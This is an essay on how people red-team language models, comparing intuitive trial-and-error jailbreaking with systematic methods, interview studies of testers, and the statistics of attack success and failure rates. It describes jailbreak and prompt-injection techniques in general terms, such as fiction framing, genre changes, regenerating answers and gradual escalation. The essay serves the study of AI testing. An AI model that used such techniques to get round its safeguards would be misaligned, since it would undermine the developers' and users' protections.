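# The alchemist mindset in adversarial testing of AI: trial-and-error craft and systematic method

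## Adversarial testing and the comparison with alchemy

Adversarial testing of AI, which most practitioners call red teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave to learn its weaknesses. When the system is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a tester can do this with little more than a keyboard, by typing a request, reading the answer, changing the wording and trying again. Many testers describe this work as experiment, intuition or magic, and some compare it to alchemy. Others work from written plans. Companies and governments rely on these tests when they judge whether a system is safe, so it matters how much each approach finds and how much it misses.

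Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, mostly for fun and in their own time. One of them described harmless games. In one, the tester wanted a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead, and succeeded by asking for the answer in a different literary form. In another, the tester wanted a fight between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's novels, and Drax, a Marvel superhero. The chatbot never produced the fight, so the tester asked for a scene in which the two sit in the woods and discuss their inner feelings, and liked that better.

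The chatbot's model is the target model, the AI system under test. The request that produced the instructions for raising the dead is a (very mild) jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt worked. In these games, the tester judged their own attempts. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, under a stated rule for counting attempts. With the fight scene as the goal, this tester achieved one goal out of two. A judge who accepted any amusing story would count two out of two for the same outputs.

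It is harder to judge whether an attack has worked when the goal is to extract hidden information. Some of the interviewees ran a model in a coding environment and wrote their own system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text. They then knew what the model was supposed to withhold and could check whether the output contained it.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

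A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, because the probability of a token is proportional to exp(score / temperature).

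Suppose that only two tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and that the refusal token's score is higher by 2. The model then refuses about 88% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 2 and 98% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the higher score, though rounding differences in the hardware can still change the result when the scores are close. A tester who sent the same request 100 times at temperature 1 would see about 12 compliant openings. One of the people who spoke to Inie and colleagues had seen similar reports, in which someone regenerates an answer 100 times, gets 12 toxic ones and announces that the model is 12% toxic. That figure applies only to one request at one temperature.

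The conversation so far is also part of the input. Another tester complained that once a chatbot has put werewolves into a story, the only remedy is to undo until there are no more werewolves. Testers often start a new session for this reason.

Developers keep changing their models, partly to block known attacks, and during the interviews, in December 2022 and January 2023, the testers saw approaches stop working from week to week. Inie and colleagues call such prompts "fragile" and add that specific techniques become outdated faster than the broader strategies behind them. One interviewee passed on someone else's observation that the classic form of prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material a model reads, meant to divert it from its user's task) did not seem to work against a model from the developer Anthropic, and wondered whether the attack had worked only from early to late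 2022. Another interviewee considered prompt injection a security hole that nobody could currently fix. They could both be right if the first was talking about a particular wording and the second about the underlying weakness.

When an attack that worked yesterday fails today, the cause may be randomness in the model's sampling, context left over from earlier messages, or a change to the model. Someone typing into a public chatbot usually can't tell which.

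### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the red in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when independent evaluators played the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of specialists to do similar work. After the intelligence failures of the early 2000s, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth turned an ad hoc practice into a taught method for challenging assumptions.

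Security testers thus inherited a fairly formal idea of red teaming. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the definition used by NIST, the US standards institute, which describes a red team as people "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Microsoft set up an AI red team on this model in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and inputs that fool classifiers.

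After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people could attack an AI system without any knowledge of computing. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise held up to then. Many of the newcomers acted out of curiosity, without authorisation, an organisation or a fixed target. AI testers adopted the name "red teaming" more fully than the discipline behind it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming began as critical thinking about a whole undertaking, including whether to build the thing at all, and has narrowed to a search for flaws in finished models. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, points out that the work loses much of its value without clear guidelines and reporting standards.

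### Craft testing and systematic testing

In craft testing, the tester searches by trial and error, guided by intuition and experience rather than a plan fixed in advance. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues about starting from a passing question, "would it do this?", and then spending an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error". In systematic testing, the tester follows a procedure, written before there are any results, that states what the tester will try, how often, and how the judge will decide.

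People can test systematically and programs can work by trial and error, so the distinction between craft and method is different from the one between people and programs. Majumdar and colleagues come close to equating the two when they write that much of today's testing could be "structured and automated" and reserve the alchemist's mindset for true red teaming.

One of the interviewed testers makes one list of 10 to 20 adversarial approaches and another of sensitive attributes, naming seven, from race to body type. The tester puts the two lists along the sides of a spreadsheet and works through the combinations to see whether the model fails more often on, say, gender than on race. The tester can fill all 70 to 140 cells by hand, and anyone can see which are still empty. However, the grid leaves out any approach that nobody thought of.

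A program can also work by trial and error, only faster than a person. It alters an attack at random, sends it to the target, keeps the new version if the judge scores it higher, and repeats this thousands of times. The program's code is itself a written procedure, but it specifies only this loop. Which attacks the program tries depends on what the target returns, and nobody can work out beforehand which kinds of failure it will find, or afterwards why the winning version scored highest. Its coverage is close to that of a human tinkerer, but its work is more repeatable because it can log every attempt.

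A related distinction is between static attacks, which a tester takes unchanged from a fixed list, and adaptive attacks, which the tester revises in response to the defence. Fixed lists suit written procedures, though a procedure can also specify how to adapt. In practice, teams combine these approaches. Microsoft's group built a software framework called PyRIT after the growing number and variety of products made fully manual testing impractical, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The group's human operators use PyRIT heavily, but it did not replace them.

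### The charge of alchemy and the reply

The alchemy comparison is older than chatbot testing and was first applied to machine learning research as a whole. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, of Google, and Benjamin Recht received the Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy". As Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reported at the time, the comparison was partly a compliment. Alchemists gave the world metallurgy, glass-making and some medicines, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi worried that systems in healthcare and public debate were coming to depend on methods whose success nobody could explain.

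Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments and did not want to slow invention down. Many listeners had heard a demand for more mathematics, which they corrected within days in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). They complained that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", when it should mean running controlled experiments that explain something, as it does for a physicist. They considered "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

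In one of their examples, researchers adjust the design of a neural network until gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, can fit it. The surviving designs suit that algorithm, so a faster optimiser can give worse results on new data, and it becomes hard to attribute the success to either the design or the algorithm. Attacks that testers tune against a single model plausibly have the same weakness, since they may work because of that model's quirks. Inie and colleagues warn that a technique that succeeds in one context may not work in another.

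Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. In his view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have practical importance. LeCun also thought the attitude was dangerous, because the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years for lack of guarantees, even though they worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under the street light because the light is better there.

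Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their first exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches are important and speed everyone up, and he shifted his complaint from theory to teaching. He said newcomers see magic because experts talk about entire models and never about small parts, and he proposed "simple experiments, simple theorems" as the remedy. LeCun accepted the point about teaching but doubted that anyone would find simple theorems about neural networks. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a blog post by a theorist, argued that tractable problems are the sensible place to start if the aim is to understand the wider subject. It also likened cryptography to alchemy in the period before Claude Shannon, and later Diffie and Hellman, gave the field its modern foundations. Cryptography is perhaps the most useful precedent for adversarial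 testing, because it too is a contest between people who build systems and people who break them.

The dispute has since shifted but not ended. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that practitioners still train networks with methods found "largely through trial and error" and, like LeCun, cite the steam engine and the aeroplane. But they argue that a theory is emerging, pointing to simple laws that already predict how performance improves with a model's size, data and computing power. They see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity, since a researcher can record every weight and step of training.

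Little of this will reach testers soon. A member of the public with a chat window sees only text, and the theory that Simon and colleagues foresee is furthest from what they call the psychology of models, the level at which a change of wording turns a refusal into an answer. LeCun's defence also fits testing less well than it fits engineering. Running a steam engine is enough to show that it works, and a successful attack is likewise enough to show that the attack works, but a test also has to support a statement about the attacks that failed and those nobody tried.

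One tester traced the community's talk of spells and demons to a "meme of machine learning being more like alchemy than science". Inie and colleagues adopted the word in their term "alchemist mindset", which describes the habit of experimenting on a model without expecting to understand why an attempt works.

### Tacit knowledge and reflection-in-action

Rahimi had asked people with good intuitions to write them down for everyone else. This may be hard because some of those intuitions may be tacit knowledge, which is skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi held that "we can know more than we can tell", and *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* connects this line with the hunches and informed guesses of anyone exploring something new.

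Tacit knowledge can delay a whole field. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes efforts to measure Q, which is higher the more slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. For about 20 years, a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million. Nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999, and some Western physicists doubted the Russians. A Glasgow team visited Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but they still could not reproduce the high values. They passed 100 million only with a second week-long visit, in June 1999.

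The Glasgow team learned to be more patient. They had been stopping when several runs agreed, whereas the visitor would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. The visitor also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread and accepted a poorer vacuum in exploratory runs, which halved the pumping time and allowed more attempts. Published reports seldom include details like these, because an expert may not realise that a newcomer needs them and the newcomer doesn't know to ask.

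Collins also notes that mistakes in this experiment nearly always lower the reading, so a low value from an inexperienced laboratory is poor evidence against a high one from Moscow. Similarly, a clumsy jailbreak attempt tends to fail, so a novice who cannot reproduce an expert's attack has not refuted it. Unlike the sapphire measurements, though, jailbreak results depend on a judge, and a lenient one can count a harmless answer as a success.

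Donald Schön studied what skilled people such as architects, psychiatrists and jazz musicians do while they work. He used the term "reflection-in-action" for thinking about what one is doing while doing it, in a way that changes what one does next. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, Schön explained to Bennett (1996) that surprise triggers this kind of thinking. For example, an architect sketches a building onto a slope, finds that its shape doesn't suit the contours, and reframes the problem while still drawing. Schön called the material's unexpected response "backtalk". He distinguished reflection-in-action from reflection on action, in which the designer stops and thinks back over the work. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1984) claimed that reflection-in-action has a rigour "both like and unlike" that of controlled experiment.

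Inie and colleagues apply the idea directly to their testers, who mostly design the activity as they do it. They quote Schön's description of such experimenting as "at once exploratory, move testing and hypothesis testing". A single new prompt can be a look at what happens, an attempt to get the forbidden answer and a check on a hunch about the model. This is efficient, but it can also make a success hard to interpret, because a tester who changed the genre, tone and length all at once doesn't know which changes mattered. A tester running the controlled experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for would change them one at a time.

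Surprise can still lead to understanding. Schön told Bennett about engineering students at MIT who used a program called Growltiger to draw bridges, load them and watch them bend. One puzzle was why a structure became stiffer as they took material away. They went back to equations they had already learned and saw for the first time what the equations meant. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot is also surprised, often many times, but has no equations to go back to.

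Such a tester can offer a record, which readers can judge for reproducibility and coverage. A result is reproducible if others who repeat the procedure get the same result, and this depends on how much of the procedure the tester was able to write down. Coverage describes how much of a stated space of possible failures the test examined and what it left unexamined.

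## What testers say in interviews

When Inie and colleagues began their interviews in December 2022, people who attacked chatbots had no agreed name for the activity. The researchers asked participants what they called it. Six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming and four said prompt injection, while gaming, hacking, jailbreaking and exploitation got two or three mentions each. At least 18 other terms came up, from "input testing" to "scrying". One participant instead offered a portrait of a "promptmancer" in a lab. The researchers chose "red teaming" themselves after analysing the interviews, and included the alchemist mindset in their definition of it. How well that definition holds depends on whom they interviewed and how they interpreted the transcripts.

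The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others (snowball sampling). They stopped at 28 interviews, when new ones no longer changed their categories much. The participants included a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), several academics, an artist, and a person who did inventory at a weed farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. The interviews lasted just under an hour on average. After the first one, the researchers realized that talk about attacks stays vague without an example, so they began asking participants to share their screen and attack a model while thinking aloud. Such demonstrations can also reveal knowledge that people have trouble putting into words.

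Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from what participants tell them instead of testing an existing hypothesis. Two of them read three transcripts together and attached short labels to passages, such as "intuition", "fragile prompts" or "systematic testing". They then invited one of the interviewees (presumably Stray, whom the paper thanks as a participant) to join the analysis. The three divided the next ten interviews among themselves, labelled two more jointly to keep their labels consistent, and left the last 13 to Inie. This means that only one person labelled each of the other 23 interviews, out of 28 in total.

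The researchers applied 265 labels to more than 2,000 interview passages, then sorted the labels into 16 groups. They chose red teaming as the central phenomenon and arranged the other groups around it as motives, context, strategies and consequences. They also catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five families. Testers change the language or encoding of a request, argue with the model, invent a world with different rules, wrap the request in fiction, or use tactics such as regenerating the answer until a different one appears.

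### Five characteristics of red teaming

The first of the definition's five parts is that red teaming is limit-seeking, meaning testers look for the edge of what a model will do. One participant described prompt engineering as getting a model to do what you want, and red teaming as getting it to do what you want but its creators don't. The participants' metaphors fit this. They most often described the model as a fortress with walls, guards and back doors, and next most often as an object that one can push into a corner.

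Red teaming is also non-malicious by the participants' own account, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. It is manual, because people write the prompts themselves. It is a team effort even among hobbyists who don't belong to a team, because they borrow and rework one another's prompts. One participant thought the active community was at most a dozen people on Twitter, and compared their exchanges to improvised theatre. The IT University of Copenhagen's *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models* describes these four traits as similar to red teaming in other fields. The remaining trait, the alchemist mindset, would then be what distinguishes the testing of language models.

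Inie and colleagues rejected the word "engineering" partly because it implies planning, which most participants did not recognise in their own work. One said the work felt more like "hacking at something with a machete". Another enjoyed calling prompts spells and models demons. This tester described mixing things together without knowing why, then watching what sticks, and disliked the idea of a toolbox because people usually know what a tool does, whereas a tester has only a "pile of powders and potions" with unknown contents.

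The same tester defended the attitude as a form of discipline, arguing that treating the work as magic helps you to "keep yourself honest" and stops you from believing your own hype about what the models can do. The argument has some merit, because a chatbot's fluent answers tempt people to explain them by what the model wants or believes, and someone who calls the result magic at least admits to having no explanation. But picturing the model as a demon to summon and command also suggests a view of how it works, and Inie and colleagues cite research showing that metaphors can influence reasoning without people noticing. The attitude also doesn't stop a tester from overrating an attack that worked once by luck.

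### Why testers improvise

The interviews give several reasons for working this way, and they are not equally good.

Models are opaque, so testers have to make sense of them from their outputs. One professional team had a methodical academic framework for attacking systems whose output was a number. When the output became text, the team went "back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months, to build a new set of tools. For this team, improvising seems to have been an early stage in learning about an unfamiliar target. Testers can still be methodical with an opaque system, just as doctors ran controlled trials of many drugs long before anyone knew how the drugs worked.

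A better reason for working by trial and error is that careful planning is often not worth the time. Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they meant to write about it. Writing a test protocol could take longer than the attack, and because developers kept blocking known attacks, the protocol might soon be useless. This reason is much weaker for a company that has to test every new version of its product, because it can reuse the protocol even after individual prompts stop working.

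Participants also described their tasks as one-off problems, with a new goal or a new model each time. Inie and colleagues compare them to "wicked problems", a term that the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for problems such as urban poverty. Wicked problems have no clear stopping rule and no complete list of possible solutions. Similarly, a red teamer stops when the output seems good enough, and nobody can list every prompt that might work. This is harmless for a hobbyist, but if a company stops testing this way, how safe its product looks depends on how long it was willing to keep testing.

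The comparison also fits badly on trial and error. Rittel and Webber held that planners can't learn this way because every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting consequences. For example, a city can't build a motorway just to see what happens. Someone testing a chatbot can start a new session and try again, and two of the techniques in the researchers' catalogue consist of doing just that. Such easy repetition makes improvising attractive, and it would also let testers run controlled experiments with little effort.

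Finally, testers rely on intuition because it seems to work. One participant said that much of the skill lies in "snap judgments about what techniques will work". NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* (2025) gives a similar account. Testers may back off when they sense that the model is about to refuse, or keep pressing with small variations when they sense that it is about to give way. The article calls this a classic artisanal activity and considers repeatability "not interesting" when the aim is to discover new weaknesses, although NVIDIA's official definition of red teaming begins with the words "Systematically testing". The article is useful as a description by people who do the work, but it is not independent support for the interview study, since it draws on that study and Derczynski works at NVIDIA.

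Many participants did have explanations for what they saw. The one who trusted snap judgments also passed on a theory that carefully spelled requests get better answers because sloppy questions on the internet tend to attract sloppy replies. Another predicted that attacks exploiting ambiguity about what is appropriate would keep working longer than attacks that tell the model to ignore its instructions. A systematic tester could check either idea. Inie and colleagues describe giving up on explanation as "one sensemaking strategy" among their participants, a more modest claim than the one in their definition.

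### Notes, screenshots and spreadsheets

Most participants had no structured way to track their prompts or the model's outputs, and many thought they should have one. One kept the record partly in memory and partly in documents that had become "a jumbled mess". Another used Apple notes and GitHub threads, and wished for more discipline. No public standards existed for storing this material, so the community's archive was mostly screenshots scattered across social media. A few people collected and annotated examples for everyone else, crediting whoever had found them.

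An archive of screenshots probably overstates how easily models fail, because people share the attempts that worked and forget the 30 before them. Memory is biased in the same way. When an interviewer asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, one participant said yes and could not think of a time when "we've not been able to succeed". A log of every attempt would show whether the participant had never failed or had only forgotten the failed attempts. It would also provide the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate an attack success rate.

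Inie and colleagues see the gap between what people do and what they think they should do as a common problem in office work. The testers' regret about not cataloguing the outputs suggests that they expected to find patterns but hadn't found the time. If they had really considered the models beyond understanding, they would have had little reason to feel bad about it.

Some participants were more organised. One crossed types of attack with identity groups in a spreadsheet. Another kept a leaderboard that scored models on several measures, and hoped to extend it to 100 models. Inie and colleagues labelled some transcript passages "systematic testing", alongside the labels "tinkering" and "magic".

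### From 28 interviews to a definition

The sample was small and mostly male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The researchers suggest that the imbalance may arise because red teaming involves tinkering, and studies have repeatedly found that women express less interest in tinkering with technology. If that is right, a mostly male sample would overstate how much of red teaming is tinkering.

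The way the researchers chose participants also accounts for some of the five characteristics. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and such people are unlikely to be criminals. They were interested in people who write prompts by hand, so they found that the activity was manual. Asking each participant to name others also tends to lead to a community whose members know one another. These characteristics may still be true, but choosing participants this way made it very unlikely that the study would find the opposite.

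The alchemist mindset is less open to this objection, because nobody selected participants for it, but the reader can see little of the evidence. Only one participant called the activity "alchemy". The powders and potions, the spells and demons, and the argument about hype all come from a single tester. Several participants (the researchers use "several" to mean 7 to 13 people) were happy to talk about having a toolbox, and only two or three rejected the idea. The broader claim that most participants did not see their work as planned depends on the researchers' reading of the transcripts, and the paper illustrates it with a handful of quotations.

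Inie and colleagues mostly decline to count opinions. They argue that a strong concern and a slight one don't add up to one and a half concerned people, and that a way of working counts even if only one person uses it. That is a fair reason to include single examples in a catalogue, but it doesn't support the paper's definition of red teaming as work that "requires an alchemist mindset". A single tester who works without that mindset would refute the definition, and the tester with the identity grid looks like one.

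The published version, which appeared in PLOS ONE in January 2025, also gives a looser definition of red teaming, roughly the "semi-structured application of different techniques" to produce adversarial content, with the results shared among peers. The grid is consistent with this definition. Inie and colleagues also note that formal red teams barely existed when they did the interviews and may work differently. They point out that later catalogues of attacks largely overlap with theirs, which is good evidence for the catalogue but has no bearing on the mindset.

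The interviews support the narrower conclusion that, in the winter of 2022–23, the most visible people attacking chatbots in public mostly improvised their methods, and some thought this was the right way to do it.

### People who build test sets

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed a very different group, people who create or reuse red teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations that anyone can run against a model. They searched public repositories, ranked the people behind the datasets by measures such as downloads and citations, and invited 76, of whom 22 accepted. All had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

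Twenty of the testers thought of red teaming as exploration. One said the search space is every possible combination of text, which is too large for anyone to search fully, so the hard part is designing a strategy for exploring it. These testers judge a strategy by its attack success rate, its coverage and the diversity of the prompts it finds, because a thousand prompts that differ by a few words test much the same thing. Some also care about efficiency, since developers charge for each query.

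The other two thought of red teaming as classification. One wanted to make chatbots contradict themselves, and the other studied users who tricked a chatbot into producing hate speech. In this approach, researchers define harm in advance, label examples of it, and measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged outputs that are harmful with the share of harmful outputs that are flagged.

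Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to training, saying that reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards) leads testers to explore and language processing leads them to classify. Their figures make this doubtful. Only four participants described their expertise as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while 14 named language models or language processing, so at least 12 of those 14 must have been in the exploration group.

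Exploration in this sense requires a stated goal and a measure of progress, which makes it much more systematic than an evening of trial and error with a chatbot. It still can't cover everything. One participant called the range of possible attacks "a moving target" and said that no dataset could claim to represent it. In practice, people measure coverage against an existing list of categories. Another participant considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks, but such a dataset could still miss risks that the taxonomy leaves out.

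Testers also rely on intuition in steps that the final numbers don't show. One participant looked at samples of output to get "a feeling of how the model is actually behaving" before adjusting the algorithm. Another read outputs by hand, noticed patterns, and turned them into instructions for an automated judge. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, after disagreeing with its creators' labels. A team that built a dataset about social stigmas kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. These may all have been good decisions, but another team following the same written method could easily have made different ones.

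The formal approach also narrowed what people tested. Nineteen of the 22 worked with single prompts, and only three studied conversations of several turns. The chatbot enthusiasts of 2022 relied heavily on conversation, for example by starting with something innocent and asking for a little more each time. Incentives may explain part of this. One dataset researcher disliked rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology", whereas several hobbyists enjoyed the online attention a clever exchange brought them. A single prompt is also much easier to store, rerun and score.

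### Testers inside organisations

*Organization Matters* interviewed 17 people working in China, including company testers, engineers, product managers and academic researchers. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Their accounts show that a tester's method can depend as much on the employer as on the model.

One tester at a social media company worked in a team of four that divided up a list of keywords the company's chatbot must not use. The team discussed only the assigned words. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. This kind of testing is systematic, and testers can easily measure how much of the list they have covered, but a chatbot can do a lot of harm without using any of the listed words.

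The same expert also heard a manager tell the testers, "Use your imaginations." The manager reasoned that the engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. In effect, this was an order to work by intuition, which has its own risk because testers can't know whether the old attacks were fixed without trying them. Someone working through a list of published attacks would have checked this.

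Knowing the system too well can also make testers less inventive. One participant said that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults along the same lines and fall into "their defense trap". Some employers didn't want their testers to succeed. Most testing took place after the product was finished, when a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted that they should let the defending team win. Another tester had helped fabricate weather disasters to test forecasting software. The leadership at first thought the results might make good promotional material, but became furious and ordered the attacks to stop after the testers found a flaw in the system's architecture that the defenders could not repair. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not mind poor compliance with safety rules as long as one competitor was worse.

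If skill at finding failures comes from experience, staffing matters too. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another organisation the whole red team was four part-time interns. Such testers may improvise because they have no other method, as they are unlikely to have developed practised intuition.

Other participants worked more systematically. One began the day by reading about new threats, then designed test plans with colleagues, set up a test environment, ran simulated attacks, analysed the results and wrote a report. Seventeen interviews in one country are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that by 2025 testers' methods varied much more than the example of the 2022 hobbyists would suggest.

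### What automation would lose

Inie and colleagues end their paper by warning that elements of the craft "are lost if we reduce it to an automated process", because the work depends on tacit knowledge. As evidence, they cite their participants' use of words such as "intuition" and "magic". They also mention the failure of Google's image generator Gemini, which depicted America's founding fathers as black people after an attempt to increase diversity. That example shows that a crude repair can cause new problems, but not that a program would have been worse than a person at finding them. The study deliberately excluded automated attacks, so it includes no comparison between the two.

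Testers in organisations had more practical doubts. Of the 15 whom *Organization Matters* counts on this point, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. One thought that robots lacked the emotional capacity to recognise some harmful content. Another, in a manual campaign, used ChatGPT to rewrite each piece of misinformation in many versions, which helped a small team compete with a larger group of defenders. A third expected that human experts would always have to supply the first examples in a new field.

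A review in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found 38 published cases of manual red teaming and 190 works on automated approaches. The gap partly reflects what people publish, since a new algorithm is easier to turn into a paper than a week of typing prompts by hand.

Majumdar and colleagues reserve the alchemist mindset for true red teaming, but they use the phrase in a different sense from Inie and colleagues. They mean thinking that goes beyond the technical, such as asking whether a problem needs AI at all or who might misuse the finished product. Answering those questions takes a good deal of understanding and hardly any trial and error. Majumdar and colleagues appear to take the opposite side from Inie and colleagues because they would automate much of today's testing and borrow from computer security, for example by using established routines for continuous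 monitoring and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave.

In their summary of good practice, Majumdar and colleagues also give the interview study a more orderly purpose than its participants had. The hobbyists' goals included discovering risks, playing games and making things to post online. The summary omits the games and posts, and treats the catalogue of 35 techniques as something like the lists of tactics that security teams already use. This is a reasonable use of the catalogue, because once somebody has described and named a technique, another tester can apply it without having discovered it, and often a program can too.

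The two groups are closer than their papers suggest. Inie, Derczynski and Majumdar all helped write garak, a free program that automatically attacks language models and reports where they fail. NVIDIA uses it alongside its human testers. When a person finds an attack that works, the company stores it and tries it on other models so that the same mistake isn't missed twice. The company doesn't store the judgment that led the tester to the attack, which a program doesn't need to replay the attack but might need to find new ones.

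## What finding or not finding a failure can show

An attack that NVIDIA's testers find and store proves that a model can fail in that way, provided that the judge was right and the attack works again. The proof is equally good whether the tester thinks of prompts as spells or tracks them in a spreadsheet. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the model might be robust or the tester might have lacked imagination. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary programs in 1970, saying that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A craft tester who keeps no record therefore loses little evidence after a success, as long as the winning prompt survives, but loses nearly all of it after a search that finds nothing.

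Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to show why finding a failure is stronger evidence than finding none. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can ever produce a certain harmful output, and the testing procedure reports a false success 1% of the time. A success that the tester can reproduce then multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by about 100. A test that finds no such output hardly changes the odds, because a model that produces it very rarely would usually pass too.

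A single success still leaves open how often the failure happens.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose that each attempt to produce a failure succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all n attempts are unsuccessful is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, that chance is about 10% for 100 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. A tester who stops after 100 attempts will miss such a failure about nine times out of ten, although a chatbot with millions of users would produce it every day.

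Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five openly available models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak wording. They sent each request to each model 10,000 times at temperature 1. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request and always picked the most likely token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 answers per request, and with more after that, so the ranking of the models depended on the number of attempts.

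A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly counts one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful has a 63% chance of producing at least one false success across 10,000 harmless answers. Angell and colleagues used a model as their judge and acknowledge that such judges make errors, so part of the rise may be due to those errors.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. This is true if a tester keeps sending one request to an unchanged model in fresh sessions, but p differs between requests. Imagine a large pool in which one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. A tester who picks one request at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of at least one success. A tester who picks 100 at random and sends each once has a 63% chance, although the average success rate is 1% in both cases.

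Real users word the same request in very different ways. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B complied with the original wording about once in 5,000 answers and with the worst rewording 45% of the time. These results suggest that craft testers are right to change the wording by habit.

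Sending every request 10,000 times takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a source where the rare event is common and then correcting for the difference. They altered the model's internal activations so that it refused less often, collected its answers, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original does therefore counts as a thousandth of a success. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which people testing a commercial chatbot from outside don't have.

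### The rule of three

The same formula also helps interpret a test without failures. If n random, independent trials produce none, the highest failure rate p reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean run would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could be zero, but it could also be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

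AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on it could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model with a known failure rate completes a test with no failures.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
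| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
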